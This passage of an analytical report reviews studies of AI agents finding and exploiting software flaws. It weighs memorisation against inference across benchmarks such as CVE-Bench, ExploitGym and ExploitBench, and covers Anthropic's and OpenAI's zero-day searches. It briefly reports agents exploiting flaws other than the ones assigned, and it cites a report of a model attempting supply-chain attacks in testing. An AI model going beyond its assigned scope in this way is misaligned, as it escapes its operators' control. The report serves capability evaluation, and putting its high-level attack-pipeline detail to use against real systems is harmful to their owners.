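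Better organisation can't make up for every missing fact. One of the 14 flaws was in a ticket-reservation program that GPT-4 had exploited in the 2024 study with descriptions. The team failed because this flaw was at an address that no page of the website mentioned. An intruder couldn't work out that address by reasoning about the visible site, and would have to read it in a description or the source code, or find it by systematic guessing.

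Zhu and colleagues tried two open models in the same team, and neither exploited any flaws. One of them, Llama 3.1, refused to take part in 31% of cases, so its score reflects unwillingness as well as inability.

### From a tenth to nine tenths on the same test

*CVE-Bench*, from March 2025, is larger and stricter. It has 40 flaws in web applications, all rated critical and published between 1 May and 14 June 2024. The agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as reading a protected database or logging in as the administrator, and a program running beside the target checks whether it has.

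The effect of the descriptions in that test is uncertain because reports of the success rates conflict. The paper's results section gives 13% without descriptions and 25% with them, but its introduction gives 13% as the rate with them. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of attacking agents that revise their own methods, lists the original results as at best 10% without descriptions and 12.5% with them, which is four versus five of the 40 flaws. The descriptions may have roughly doubled the agents' success or helped them exploit only one more flaw.

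Either way, the gain was much smaller than in Fang and colleagues' study. The agents ran on GPT-4o and often failed in ways that a description of the flaw doesn't prevent. Some misused their tools or stopped exploring too soon, and some wasted their attempts on the server that was grading them.

The test also shows that a tool can contain knowledge. One team of agents had sqlmap, a public program that automates a familiar type of database attack. In one case, the agents' own attempts failed 12 times before they went back to sqlmap, which extracted the data. The agents had to recognise when to use it, but its programmers had supplied the technique. Rules that stop a model from looking things up would not remove this help unless they also covered tools.

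Scores have since risen sharply. The same table in *CyberEvolver* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at 90% in February 2026. OpenAI reports in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 that the model did slightly better than its predecessors. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 tasks and gave the model no description or source code, so it had to probe each application from outside. The score is the success rate for single attempts, rather than the best of five.

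Part of that rise may come from memorisation. By February 2026 the flaws had been public for about 20 months, and the benchmark's data and code had been online for nearly a year. A recent model could have learned about both in training. If it recognised an application and recalled the flaw in its 2024 version, it could pass without having to discover the flaw.

Grading faults may also explain some of it. OpenAI used the original version of the test, in which auditors later found validity problems. Version 2.0 corrected these, and version 2.1 changed one of the criteria for success, which is why *CyberEvolver* used 2.1.

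Another plausible explanation for the 90% result involves neither memory nor bad grading. OpenAI's own security experts consider the flaws "relatively straightforward", so a much more capable model might find most of them by ordinary testing. The card also describes a harder trial, in which GPT-5.5 looked for flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers. It found promising errors but didn't turn them into a complete working exploit. We would expect this gap equally whether the model remembered the benchmark's flaws or those flaws were easy, so we can't tell from the 90% result which explanation is right.

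### Choosing flaws the model can't have read about

The most direct way to exclude recall is to use flaws that became public after the model's training cut-off. Fang and colleagues did this for 11 of their flaws, and Zhu and colleagues did it for all of theirs. The method's major weakness is that flaws too new for one model to have seen become possible training material for the next, as has happened to *CVE-Bench*.

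In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test that they can move to a newer version of Windows when newer models arrive. They date each flaw by the update that fixed it, because an update can reveal a flaw even without an advisory. By comparing those dates with each model's cut-off or release date, they calculated that at most 27 of 248 findings could reflect a fix the model had seen.

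A model may have seen a flaw in training even if the official fix came after its training cut-off, because the flaw could have come up earlier in a bug tracker or a conference talk. The cut-off date itself usually comes from the developer, and outsiders can't check it against the training data.

A new flaw can also be a near-copy of an old one. A payroll program in *CVE-Bench* had the same type of error in two places, so a model that had read about one would have a good idea how to find the other. A late disclosure date shows that the model didn't learn about this particular flaw, but the model may still have known that the program was prone to that type of error.

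Researchers can also write new programs for the test and keep them private. As Kim and colleagues note, the benchmark SRE-Bench does this, but agents answer questions about how the programs work and don't have to find flaws. Programs written for a test may also be simpler, or have more obvious flaws, than software developed over 20 years.

### Disguising the code

When the flaws are already public, researchers can try to make them harder to recognise. The best recent example is *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026), which describes a pair of agents that look for flaws in AI-agent software and then attack it. One agent reads the source code and reports ways an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation. The other tests those reports on a running copy of the program. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex. The test set has 72 flaws from 12 open-source projects, all publicly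 reported from 2023 to 2025, so the model may well have seen some of them before.

To test for this, they altered the programs containing 20 of the flaws. They renamed functions, classes and variables, deleted the programmers' comments, and moved the file containing the flaw. The altered programs still had to run properly, and the known exploit still had to work on them. If the model had been recognising familiar names or file locations, the changes should have made it less successful.

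They made little difference. Over three runs, the agent that reads code identified the flaw in 71.7% of cases with the original programs and 68.3% with the altered ones. The pairs of runs show how small the change is:

| Result in 60 pairs of runs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Found in both versions | 39 |
| Found only in the original | 4 |
| Found only in the altered version | 2 |
| Found in neither | 15 |

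Only six pairs differ, and they split four to two. If the alterations had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about two-thirds of the time.

This is good evidence that the agent didn't depend on superficial cues, at least on these 20 flaws, but weaker evidence against recall in general. Liang and colleagues kept each program's dependencies and behaviour the same and didn't try larger structural changes, so a model could probably still identify the project. If it had memorised that an old version failed to check a certain kind of input, renaming variables wouldn't prevent it from recalling that. A more revealing test would be to repair the known flaw and see whether the model still reports it, as a model relying on memory would tend to do. The alteration test also covers only the reading of code, not the attacks.

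The full system, which had the source code but no descriptions of the flaws, found and exploited 59.3% of the 72 flaws. OpenAI's ordinary Codex agent, running on the same model, found and exploited 38.4%, or 46.3% when allowed as much computation as the full system. Because the stored knowledge was the same, the difference must come from how the systems organised the work, though one may have been better at getting the model to recall what it knew.

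One failure is hard to explain if the model was only recalling reports. The Codex agent opened the file that contained a publicly reported flaw in AutoGPT, then moved on to an unrelated file without mentioning the problem. The flaw came from how two parts of the program worked together, and the agent failed to connect them. If GPT-5.1-Codex had learned about this flaw in training, that knowledge didn't help it find the flaw here.

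Liang and colleagues can't inspect the training data of a model that OpenAI runs on its own servers, so they "do not claim contamination-free evaluation". They add that remembered coding patterns or attack strategies may have contributed to the results. The same limitation applies to nearly every study that tests a commercial model on public flaws. It should affect how we judge the 59.3% itself more than how we judge the gap between the two systems, because both had the same opportunity to remember.

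The agent that carries out attacks succeeded on 88% of the flaws when the researchers described them. That allows a comparison with the earlier studies:

| Study | Model | Attempts | With description | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Best of five | 87% | 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4 | Best of five | About 76% | 42% |
| *CVE-Bench* | GPT-4o | Best of five | 12.5% or 25% | 10% or 13% |
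| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5.1-Codex | Single | 88% | 59% |

Models must have become somewhat less dependent on being told about a flaw, since Zhu and colleagues got much of the improvement from the same generation of model by organising it better. But two differences in the last row favour the condition without descriptions. The agents had the source code, and many of the flaws were public before the model came out. As models are trained on more recent material, they are more likely to know about a flaw already, so withholding its description deprives them of less information. A high score without a description was quite strong evidence of inference in 2024, when the flaws were newer than the training data, but it is weaker evidence now unless the researchers use new flaws.

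### Cutting off the internet and checking the result

Test designers can stop an agent from looking up the answer by cutting off its internet access. Fang and colleagues didn't do this, and Zhu and colleagues checked by hand that their agents hadn't searched for the flaws. Kim and colleagues blocked every outside connection except the one to the model. Some agents tried to reach other sites, including Microsoft's security advisories.

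Isolating a model from the internet stops it from looking up exploits but doesn't remove what it learned in training. Kim and colleagues therefore attribute their agents' findings to both analysis of the program and "prior knowledge", without trying to separate the two. Isolation also doesn't remove what the testers themselves provide, such as an attack tool or a folder of documents. It may also make a model look less dangerous than it would be if used by a criminal, who would have no reason to block its access to a search engine.

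Requiring a working result guards against a different error, which is giving credit to a model that has memorised a CVE entry and can describe the flaw convincingly but can't exploit it. Kim and colleagues therefore replayed every reported crash on fresh copies of Windows. They rejected 58 of 334 reports, and nearly all of those 58 produced no crash in any replay. Liang and colleagues go further by requiring the attack to match the flaw that the first agent reported, so their system can't find one flaw and get credit for exploiting an easier one.

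Even the strictest grading can't show whether an agent remembered an exploit or invented it, because both work equally well. The record of what the agent tried can help. In the *CVE-Bench* payroll program, an agent failed with several types of attack before it got in through the login form, which was not the flaw in the description. That looks like trial and error, since an agent that remembered the weakness would presumably have gone straight to it. Going straight to the right place is weaker evidence of memory, because the agent may be recalling a report or may just be starting where experienced testers usually start.

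Each of these controls leaves a different gap, so the most convincing studies use several together. Kim and colleagues combined dated fixes, isolated agents and replayed crashes. They estimate that at least 221 of the 248 findings can't have come from a published fix that the model had seen, though their test required only a crash, not a working exploit.

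## What must a model work out to turn a disclosed flaw into a working exploit?

How much an intruder still has to work out once a flaw is public depends on what others have published about it. If somebody has released a finished exploit, the intruder only has to run it against a machine that still has the flaw. The task is much harder when the vendor has released a patch and little else, and the program is a browser or an operating system with several layers of protection.

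Experts have usually needed weeks to exploit the harder flaws. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 disclosed flaws took a month or more to exploit. According to *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a given flaw in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, even if the flaw is already public. Google would be unlikely to offer this if disclosure left little to work out.

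### What a patch leaves open

A patch shows where the error was and what the maintainers changed. For a simple error, such as the missing check on the library's login page, that can be enough to show how to get in.

Errors in handling memory leave the attacker more to infer. Suppose a patch adds a check on the length of a document's title. An attacker can guess that when a title was too long, the old program wrote part of it into memory meant for something else. But the patch doesn't show how to get such a title to the vulnerable code, since another part of the program may reject it first. It also doesn't show what the title overwrites, which determines whether the attacker gains some control or merely crashes the program. The attacker also has to get past the surrounding protections, which the patch doesn't describe.

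*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents turn a patch into a proof of concept. It used 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from a Google rewards programme whose entrants had already exploited them. The agent received the patch, could read the source code and run the unpatched kernel, and had no internet access. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it triggered 56 flaws in a single run and 64 over repeated runs. An attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average.

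The agent got much of its help from the plain-English notes that programmers attach to each fix. When Pu and colleagues removed these notes, the number of flaws it triggered in a single run fell from 56 to 39. Most of the drop came from fixes whose notes mentioned a problem. For the 13 fixes whose notes didn't, removing the notes made no overall difference.

When the agents failed, the obstacle was seldom getting the kernel to run the faulty code. In every failed run where the agent set its debugger to pause at chosen lines of code, the kernel reached at least one of those lines. Pu and colleagues also studied 13 flaws that no version of the agent had triggered and for which a human write-up existed. In eight of these cases, the agent had misunderstood the error. In one of the eight, the agent kept trying to corrupt one type of object because the patch and its note mentioned it, but the flaw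 corrupted a related type that neither mentioned.

Better tools didn't make up for such misunderstandings. Taking away the debugger lowered the success rate by only one percentage point, because the agent mostly used it to confirm what it already believed. The agent also had much more trouble with flaws that depend on two events happening at almost the same moment, triggering 29% of those compared with 64% of the rest.

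### From patch to exploit in Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic asked models for a working exploit, where Pu and colleagues had stopped at a crash. The Firefox half of the Anthropic study used 18 fixes to the browser's JavaScript engine, and the models attacked the engine alone, without the rest of the browser's protections. All 21 flaws in the Windows half let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine, so the test assumed the attacker already had such an account.

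The strongest model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. With three attempts at each of the 18 Firefox flaws, it triggered 14. The first proof of concept took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 took no more than 40 minutes. The model then turned eight of the 14 flaws into exploits, the first in just under an hour and the last after roughly 12 hours. These times come from the fastest successful attempt at each flaw.

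On Windows, where the models had no source code, Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours for about $2,200. It exploited eight of them for $15,700, or roughly $2,000 each.

Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards off, did worse. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the Firefox flaws and exploited two. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each, and the other two models exploited none. Opus 4.5 triggered only two of the flaws, the fewest of any model whose score Xiao and colleagues give. On Windows, Opus 4.8 triggered 15 flaws, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered 13 each, but none of them produced an exploit.

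Xiao and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that one person with "no specialized expertise" can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the flaws in each set, and the slowest Firefox exploit took much longer than an afternoon. Specialists had also run the Windows files through analysis programs in advance and written scripts that ran each attempt and reported any crash. As Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, a real attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But a skilled attacker could prepare the same tools, and would then get several weeks of expert work for about $2,000.

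The study also casts some doubt on the ratings owners use to decide what to patch first. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14 Windows flaws that Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Triggering a flaw isn't the same as exploiting it, so this alone doesn't contradict Microsoft, but the model also exploited one of the flaws rated "unlikely".

### Why similar models differ so much at exploitation

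Opus 4.8 triggered 15 Windows flaws and Mythos Preview triggered 18, but Opus 4.8 built no exploits while Mythos Preview built eight. A weaker model might fall behind because its crashes are less useful, so a fairer comparison gives every model the same crashes. *Firefox 147*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that Anthropic did this with an earlier version of Firefox. Mythos Preview gained full control in 72.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6. The summary also lists results with the "top 2 bugs" removed, presumably because those two accounted for many of the successes, so the attempts don't amount to tests of 50 independent flaws. Still, the gap between models remains when they don't have to trigger the flaw themselves.

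Part of the gap could arise because an exploit is a chain of steps, and a failure at any of them can stop it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 60% of ten-step chains, while one that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes about 11%. A moderate difference in per-step reliability then looks like a difference in kind. In several Windows attempts, Opus 4.8 built most of the pieces of an exploit but couldn't join them. When Xiao and colleagues gave the models 50 attempts at triggering each of 18 Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were that reliable on only one.

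Persistence also matters. In *ExploitGym*, Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that the flaw was impossible to exploit. Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, even with six hours available, whereas Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits well after two hours.

But neither reliability nor persistence fully explains where the models get stuck. Lee and Brumley divided exploitation into 16 measurable stages, from running the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, and tested nine models on 41 disclosed flaws in V8. The models had the patch, the source code, debugging tools and 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one action. V8's usual protections were on, including its sandbox, which confines damage to one region of memory. For a selection of the models, the table shows the number of flaws on which each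 model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

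Nearly all the public models failed to get out of the sandbox. Lee and Brumley think that these models lacked the necessary reasoning rather than time, because the failed attempts didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit. Their coaching experiment supports this. When the test program urged models to keep going, the number of flaws GPT-5.5 used to gain control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22, but the number it used to get outside fell from two to one. With OpenAI's own agent program, Codex, GPT-5.5 did run its own code, but only on one flaw.

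Results also depended on the type of flaw. The public models did best on a group of flaws where the relevant code is compact and the route from error to control is short and well documented. They gained no control from flaws in V8's optimising compiler. This compiler rewrites code as it runs, so an attacker has to follow the effects of an error through several stages. Mythos Preview succeeded with both types. This may be because the public models relied more on documented routes, while Mythos Preview was better at inferring undocumented ones.

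Lee and Brumley's main result for full control is 18 of the 41 flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, give a figure of 21 in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* by combining the runs with and without coaching. An uncoached Mythos Preview attempt cost about $204 on average, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5.

Tests of whether a model can trigger a flaw can therefore miss most of the difference that matters to an owner with good defences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* makes a similar point about the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Both models scored near the maximum on many of them, so those tests could show little of the difference in exploit development.

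### When the model uses a different flaw

*ExploitGym* focuses on the step from a crash to a working exploit. Of its 898 cases, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. For each case, agents get a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default they don't get the patch. They had two hours per case, with the usual protections turned off.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases, GPT-5.5 in 120 and GPT-5.4 in 54. None of the other four models succeeded in more than 15. GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12, so the ranking depends partly on the target. The maximum possible score is unknown, because some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit.

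Those successes count only attacks that used the assigned flaw. An agent proved that it had broken in by reading a secret file, and an AI judge then checked how it had done so. Mythos Preview read the secret in 226 cases, 69 of them without using the assigned flaw. GPT-5.5 read it in 210 cases, 90 of them without using the assigned flaw. Most often in these cases, the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. More rarely, it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked elsewhere in the program.

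The paper concludes that agents can find and exploit flaws "even without prior knowledge" of them. The unintended successes don't quite establish that, because many of the programs were old versions, and the paper notes that agents may already know about flaws in them. The judge was also supposed to reject attacks that copied a known public exploit, so some of the unintended successes may be such copies. We would need to trace each of the other flaws to learn whether it was new to everyone, or at least to the model.

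For an owner, though, the other flaw's presence matters more than its origin. A neglected program usually has several flaws, and fixing the publicized one may not keep out an agent that can switch to another. The 69 and 90 cases are good evidence that agents can switch without being told to, whether they remember the other flaw or discover it.

### What the protections change

*ExploitGym* then reran the successful cases with standard protections on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The other four models had no successes left. The protections had the most effect in ordinary programs, where Mythos Preview kept 25 of 107 successes, and less in V8, where it kept 17 of 38.

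Agents often got past protections without needing anything new. The paper gives examples of how they did it, and for most of them it cites previously published descriptions. The agents still had to adapt those methods to a specific flaw in a specific version of the program, which they couldn't have looked up in any publication. In this report's terms, the general technique was probably stored knowledge and the details of the target were inferred. At least one exploit appears to be an exception, since Mythos Preview exploited V8 with a technique that, as far as Lee knew, nobody had published.

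### Scores of newer models

Models released since these studies score much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench for the company's September model. According to Epoch AI, the public ranking uses the average share of the 16 achievements that a model reaches, so a model can score well without ever gaining full control. A score of 100% would mean reaching every achievement on every flaw, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI pooled five attempts per flaw, which gives a higher figure than averaging whenever the attempts differ.

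On *ExploitGym*, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 42.4% for Astra, 30.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 30.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5. Mythos Preview's 157 successes come to 17.5%. If the time limits and other conditions were comparable, the best score more than doubled in about four months. Anthropic also reports that its Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on both benchmarks. OpenAI's figures, like those in the original studies, come from models without their production safeguards, so they don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.

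A model can score higher on disclosed flaws and still fail to break into some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but never successfully attacked "fully hardened" ones. According to noze, OpenAI's own experts did see Astra break into hardened browsers. The two teams may have tested different targets or meant different things by "hardened".

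### How much could be memory?

Most of the flaws in ExploitBench and ExploitGym had been public for months or years before the tests, so the models may have read about them in training. Lee and Brumley shuffled the layout of memory between checks, so a model would fail if it copied exact memory addresses from a published exploit, but could still pass if it remembered the method and worked out the new addresses. They also told the models to disregard any prior knowledge of a flaw, but an instruction can't remove stored knowledge. In the records, they saw models recalling general techniques and types of error, much as a human expert would, rather than reproducing particular exploits, though they don't claim to have ruled out such copying in every case.

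The same doubt applies to OpenAI's 100% score. According to Socket, OpenAI warns that earlier exposure to old flaws may inflate it. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different known one.

Several of the studies include flaws that became public after the models' knowledge cut-offs:

| Study | Model | Task | Flaws after the cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
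| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Trigger Linux flaws | 42 | 22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Mythos Preview | Trigger Windows flaws | 21 | 18 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Mythos Preview | Exploit Windows flaws | 21 | 8 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Mythos Preview | Find and exploit smart-contract flaws | 12 | 12 |
| noze, on OpenAI's test | GPT-6 Astra | Exploit V8 flaws | 20 | 39% |

Pu and colleagues' agent triggered 52% of the flaws fixed after the cut-off and 59% of those fixed before it. The difference could easily be chance, but with only 100 flaws, memory could also have raised the agent's success rate on the older ones by perhaps 20 percentage points or more. The result for the newer flaws is more informative than the comparison, because the agent triggered about half of them without having read about them.

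The Windows results are stronger because the task was to take over the machine, and Mythos Preview could neither recall nor look up an exploit for any of the eight flaws. Xiao and colleagues don't claim that the Firefox flaws were too recent for the model to recall exploits for them, but most probably were, because Mozilla shipped those fixes in late February and March 2026.

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and pay out money. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that thieves had attacked after 1 January 2026, the latest knowledge cut-off among those models. Mythos Preview had to find each flaw itself and steal the funds in a simulation. It succeeded with all 12 within eight attempts each, taking a simulated $35 million. It had no patch or description to work from, so these attacks relied less on supplied knowledge than the Windows attacks did. But smart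 contracts are much smaller programs than an operating system, and success on them is weak evidence of success against hardened software.

*ExploitGym* gives only one detailed example, a flaw in V8 disclosed in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's cut-off. The disclosure included a five-line input that crashed a special version for developers but produced only a harmless error message in the ordinary version. GPT-5.4 worked out the underlying cause, found a different way to trigger the flaw, and used it to gain full control, but it failed when the standard protections were on.

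Astra scored lower on newer V8 flaws, perhaps partly because it couldn't rely on memory, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI tested Astra on 20 serious flaws from June to August 2026, all of which became public after its stated cut-off. Astra scored 39%, compared with 100% on the older set, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%, compared with 78.5%. The 39% is apparently the rate at which Astra achieved full control, with no credit for partial progress. It must also be an average over several attempts, since 39% of 20 isn't a whole number, whereas the 100% combines the best results from five attempts. Some of the drop may also be because the newer flaws were harder to exploit.

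We can't say how much of the drop is due to memory without a score for the old flaws on the same measure. ThaiCERT reports that Astra succeeded on the newer flaws more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol while producing about half as much text. If neither model had read about those flaws, better recall of them can't explain the difference.

Even when the flaws were recent, the models could draw on published methods for taking control of Windows and V8. A model that did not know those methods would have had to reinvent them within the time limit, and none of these studies tested whether any model could.

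## Have models found flaws that nobody knew of?

Language models have found flaws that nobody had reported before, and in the best-documented cases the software's maintainers confirmed the flaw by fixing it. The oldest published example had been in its program for 27 years. The total number is much less certain. Anthropic and OpenAI report hundreds or thousands, but outsiders have checked only some of them. A previously unknown flaw also doesn't always let an intruder into a system.

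### The first finds

One of the first finds came in 2024, when Big Sleep, an agent that Google built to look for zero-days, found a flaw in SQLite, a small database program that runs inside many phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits Big Sleep with helping to find critical flaws in SQLite.

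In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported that OpenAI's o3 model had found a new flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* explains that o3 had no tools and could only read the code Heelan gave it. He was testing whether it could find flaws he already knew about from his own search of the code. According to Beebom's *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*, o3 found one of those known flaws in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. The model found the new flaw when it read about 12,000 lines of the code, and Linux's developers have fixed it.

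In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for programs that find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real software. *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security* (2024) reused a task from an earlier round, in which a program had to produce an input that triggered each flaw planted in a copy of the web server Nginx. A planted flaw is new to the program that finds it but not to the organisers, so Boden would call finding one psychological novelty. According to DARPA, the finalists' programs also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

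OpenSSL is a harder target. Industry estimates suggest that it encrypts at least two-thirds of internet traffic, and experts have spent years searching it for flaws. In its autumn 2025 security release, OpenSSL announced four flaws with 2025 CVE numbers. One team's AI system had found three of them, two of moderate severity, according to the team's own account, *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (the title refers to a later batch). This record is stronger evidence than most because OpenSSL's maintainers, not the finders, decided which reports to announce.

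### How Anthropic searched with Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview that describes a much larger search. For each run, they put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated workspace with no internet connection. They then gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. At the end, it reported either that it had found nothing or a flaw with a proof of concept.

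Many copies of a model with the same prompt tend to find the same flaw, so Carlini and colleagues assigned each copy a different file. The model first scored every file from 1 to 5 on how likely it was to contain something interesting. A file that only defined constants would get a 1, and one that handled logins or data from the internet would get a 5. The runs went from the highest-scoring files to the lowest. Another copy of the model then read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important. This step removed real flaws that would affect almost nobody.

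People chose the programs, but in nearly all of the discoveries they gave no help after the first prompt. In this report's terms, the source code was supplied knowledge, and the models inferred the flaws.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was the 27-year-old flaw, which would let an attacker crash the machine over a network but not break in or read its files. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. An attacker would therefore have had to pay for the failed runs too.

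The best published example of a flaw that lets an attacker break in is a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, a related operating system. The team changed the prompt only to ask for exploits, so that it could report the most severe flaws first. After several hours and hundreds of files, the model produced an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet full control of a server that runs FreeBSD's file-sharing service. An independent company later showed that the older Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. The flaw was unusually easy to exploit because the usual protections against this type of error did not cover that code.

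The published results varied a good deal from target to target:

| Target | What the model achieved | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Crashed the machine over a network | Patched |
| FFmpeg (video software) | Crashed the program | Some flaws patched |
| FreeBSD | Took full control over a network | Public, with a CVE number |
| Linux, with an ordinary account | Gained full rights, nearly a dozen times | Unpatched or only just patched |
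| Linux, over a network | Found flaws but built no exploit | Not given separately |
| Virtual-machine software | Found a flaw but built no exploit | Unpatched |
| Major web browsers | Built exploits, some with human help | Unpatched |

The two failures in the table concern barriers that many organisations rely on. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model found errors that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. In the virtual-machine software, which is the kind cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems apart, the model found a flaw that could crash the host machine, but it couldn't use the flaw to gain access.

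Reports of finds don't always make that difference clear. Nicholas Carlini told a security conference in 2026 that he had "a number of remotely exploitable heap buffer overflows in the Linux kernel", according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. He had found them with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had never found one before. By "exploitable" he presumably meant that flaws of this type can be exploited, not that he had done it. If he had already had a working remote attack on Linux, the failure reported in April would be hard to explain.

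### Who has checked Anthropic's finds

Carlini and colleagues say they found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. When they published, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so outsiders could examine very few.

Anthropic hired professional security contractors to check the model's reports before sending them to maintainers. In 89% of the 198 reports they had reviewed, the contractors gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model, and in 98% they were within one level of it. This is good evidence that the model's reports weren't mostly nonsense. But the contractors worked for Anthropic, and Anthropic sent them the reports that it considered most severe. If nearly all of those reports had one of the top two ratings, close agreement would be easier to reach than across the whole range. Carlini and colleagues estimate that they have over a thousand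 more critical flaws if the agreement holds for the rest, but that estimate applies a result from the reports Anthropic considered most severe to thousands that nobody had reviewed.

For some of the flaws it couldn't describe, Anthropic published a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash or later substitute a different document that matches. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Until then, the hash shows only that Anthropic had some document in April, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the documents could be empty.

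The published flaws have been checked better. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how an outsider used a different AI workflow to reproduce an OpenBSD crash, apparently the one Anthropic had found, on a running copy of the system. He steered the model by hand and knew there was something to find, so his result is stronger evidence that the flaw is real than that other models could discover it. Support for the FreeBSD exploit comes from the company that repeated it with Opus 4.6.

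Somebody may have found these flaws earlier and kept quiet, but that would explain how a model with no internet access found them only if the discovery had leaked into the training data.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In October 2026, OpenAI searched for flaws that let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine gain full control of it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published the following month, reports 948 such flaws. In April, Mythos Preview's total was nearly a dozen such exploits, though Anthropic had divided its effort among many programs.

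OpenAI split the work among groups of agents using an unreleased model. The first group picked out security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach. The second read that code and listed possible flaws. Other agents tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine, then tried to exploit the most promising ones on a common Linux distribution with its standard protections on. The kernel was the latest version, so none of the flaws was an old one that the machine's owner had forgotten to patch.

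| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Code selected | 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the kernel |
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws triggered | 1,724 |
| Exploits that gave full rights | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. The agents also produced 291 proofs of concept for flaws that leak information. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that incorrect analysis apparently accounted for only 3% of the candidate flaws the agents couldn't trigger.

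OpenAI's whole scan for Linux root exploits, including the manual analysis, took ten days, which is very fast for hundreds of exploits of this kind. The headline of The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) makes it sound even faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives 12 hours for listing the candidates and 30 hours for triggering them.

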